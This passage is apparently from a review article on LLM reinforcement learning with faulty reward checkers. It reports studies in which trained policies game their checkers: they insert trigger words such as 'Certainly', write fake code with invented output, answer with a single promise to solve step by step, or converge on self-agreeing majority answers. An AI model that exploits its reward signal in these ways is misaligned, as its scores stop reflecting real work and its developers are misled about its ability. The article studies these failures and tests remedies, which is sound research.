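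The kind of error explains much of this conflict. Random reversals favour no particular wrong answer, so over many questions they partly cancel out. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were answers that a model had given. For Lena's shopping bill, such a label might be $85.50, the result of applying the voucher before the discount. Whenever the question appears, every attempt with this mistake then gets a reward, and right answers get none.

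*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a label affects training only if the policy can produce the matching answer. If the label were $412, probably none of the attempts would match it, so all would get a reward of zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question under GRPO. A wrong label therefore does active harm when the policy is already inclined to make the same mistake.

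The measured losses also differ less than the papers' titles suggest. *Checking the Checkers* reports Zhu and Kang's average loss as 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of verdicts reversed.

Still, the kind of error can't be the whole explanation. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of verdicts at random, although *J* was still 0.4. According to the survey, random errors in *Noise-corrected GRPO* lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That paper trained its policies for a fixed time and penalised them for moving away from their starting point, so they couldn't simply catch up later.

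### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones, because nothing it writes makes a random false accept more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect answer checker, which let them track the policy's true accuracy during training.

The policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. The table shows accuracy on another 500 questions.

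| Planted error | Qwen3 | OLMo3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
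| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends close to the result of clean training, although OLMo3 had not caught up by the end of training when the checker rejected half of its right answers. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early. The rise before a plateau can also be misleading, because the untrained Qwen3 model scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers with less randomness, which makes 64.3% a small gain.

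Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose.

Systematic false accepts were much worse. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no reward differences to learn from. *J* fell from well above zero to zero during training.

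A checker with a lower initial error rate can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy's final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo3. The researchers think the one-sided checker was teaching the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

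The two planted words had different effects because the policy learned more than the words themselves. With "Certainly", it opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote what looked like a program, which it could not run, and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one of these solutions gave about −33.05.

Egashira and colleagues proposed measuring this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to all the outputs containing a phrase. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears only in the two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1, while a phrase that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

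They then trained OLMo3 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

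Phrases that correlated with right answers led to plateaus, while those that correlated with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start but usually faded if they were rare. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

This explains the outcomes better than it could predict them in practice, because developers need a true checker to calculate a phrase's conditional advantage and must know which phrase fools the critic. The same error can also affect different policies differently. An instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python", so that error did not harm it, but the model collapsed in most tests where the checker accepted approximate answers.

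An unreliable trigger did much less damage. When "python" produced a false accept only 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed permanently, and at 50% training was nearly normal. A policy that answers 90% of problems correctly can get an average reward of 0.9 without the trigger, so relying on a trigger that works half the time is a worse strategy.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the true checker on some of the training steps. When they used it once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, and training that would have collapsed did so more slowly. Using it every second step could prevent the collapse. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with right answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, so the policy learned only from the true checker.

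The pattern held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model. But the researchers planted simple errors in a single arithmetic task, and real critics have several weaknesses at once that nobody has listed in advance.

### Training against real step critics

Real step critics can fail just as badly when their scores are the only reward. In October 2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* had already reported that adding a step critic's scores to a reward for right answers made the trained model worse. Some of the model's steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

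In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a critic's scores as the reward. They did this with two open critics. Skywork's critic estimates the chance of success after each step, and they used its last estimate as the reward. Qwen's critic is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score of any step.

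With the Skywork critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen critic, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence that promised to solve it step by step. That sentence contains no wrong step, so a critic that checks only for mistakes has no basis for lowering the reward.

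To find out what the Skywork critic had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. They used new problems from AIME 2025:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

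This was a severe test because AIME problems were far too hard for such a small policy. Neither critic had many right solutions to reward, so exploiting the critic was the easiest way to a higher score. The results don't show that step critics are useless on problems the policy can sometimes solve. They fit VeriGate's earlier results, where a step critic helped when it scored only the groups with no right answer and did harm when it replaced the answer checker.

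### When the policy votes on its own answers

Some methods use neither a critic nor an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as right, and rewards the answers that match it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen some of the problems before.

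The method can work because a vote among a policy's answers is often more accurate than a single attempt. If the policy gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the vote picks the right answer, and training pushes its frequency from 45% towards 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common one, training pushes the frequency of the right answer towards zero. Overall accuracy can rise as long as questions where the vote is right are more common than questions where it is wrong.

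In effect, the policy learns to give its majority answer every time, which adds little new ability. The survey cites a study of majority-vote training in which three models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. Average accuracy stayed flat or rose, which hid the loss.

At the start of TTRL's training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. This sounds reassuring, but a reward can be right simply because it rejects a wrong answer. Imagine 16 attempts at a hard problem. Three agree on the same wrong answer, one is right, and the other twelve are all different and wrong. The vote correctly rejects those twelve, so 75% of the rewards are right. But it accepts 3 of the 15 wrong answers and rejects the only right one, so

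*J* = 1 − 3/15 − 1 = −0.2

Training on this question makes the policy worse, although most of its rewards are correct.

Longer training makes the problem worse, because agreement earns a reward whether or not the answer is right. A policy that answered 7 to every question would always agree with itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) tested such rewards on full training sets. According to *Checking the Checkers*, all of them eventually collapsed, even the most stable by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

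Rewarding a policy for confidence in its own answers has the same weakness. In one study that the survey describes, a fixed copy of the policy measured confidence, and the policy began to exploit that copy around step 100. Measuring confidence with the current policy worked for all 150 steps of that experiment, but longer runs elsewhere collapsed.

A few outside checks can prevent much of this. The survey gives three examples:

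- When a policy's majority answer also had to pass a proof check in Lean, average scores on nine tests nearly matched those from training on known answers, at 35.40 and 35.56 for one model.
- Buying labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random.
- A checker that ran code helped even though only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were right. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote beat an ordinary majority vote in all 15 comparisons, while discarding the others did harm.

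In the last example, the other answers could still outweigh a wrong verdict from the critic in the weighted vote, but discarding rejected answers made every false rejection final.

### Remedies and what each was tested on

If the errors are random and developers know how often they occur, they can correct for them. One of Cai and colleagues' two methods replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − *f*) / *J*

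For the critic that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, this gives a reward of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for an accepted solution and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a right solution and 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0 for a wrong one, just as with a perfect checker. The individual rewards vary more as *J* gets smaller, because the method divides by *J*.

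GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply it afterwards. Egashira and colleagues point out that the correction then works much like a larger update size, which is plausible if random errors mainly slow learning down. Cai and colleagues' other method needs only the false-rejection rate, which a small language model estimates during training by rechecking some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

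The table lists these and other remedies, with most results as *Checking the Checkers* reports them.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the rewards for known error rates | Random errors, rejected formats and real checkers | Gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers |
| Recheck rejected answers with a small model | False rejections by fixed rules | Gained 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
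| Use a much more accurate answer checker | False rejections by fixed rules | Gained 0.8 points |
| Recheck the answer key | Labels based on models' mistakes | The only remedy that worked for these labels |
| Retrain a judge on its false accepts | One policy and one judge | Prevented all eight collapses, but the judge still had other weak spots |
| Use a true checker on some steps | Planted errors in arithmetic | Needed every tenth step for a plateau and every second for a collapse |

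The results show that a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another. Cai and colleagues' second correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even when it was given the true error rates. The correction assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected, but a wrong label causes all the right answers to its own question to be rejected and doesn't affect other questions.

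Fixed rules reject many correct solutions, and rechecking the rejected answers with a small model takes little compute and recovers good ones. The survey cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. But rechecking doesn't remove false accepts, and the small model may add more. The study that tested this method didn't report how many.

False accepts that a policy can learn to trigger are the most dangerous critic errors, and their remedies are the least tested. *Checking the Checkers* found only seven studies that had tried a defence against them during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. No single remedy in the survey had worked against all of random errors, exploitable false accepts and other systematic errors.
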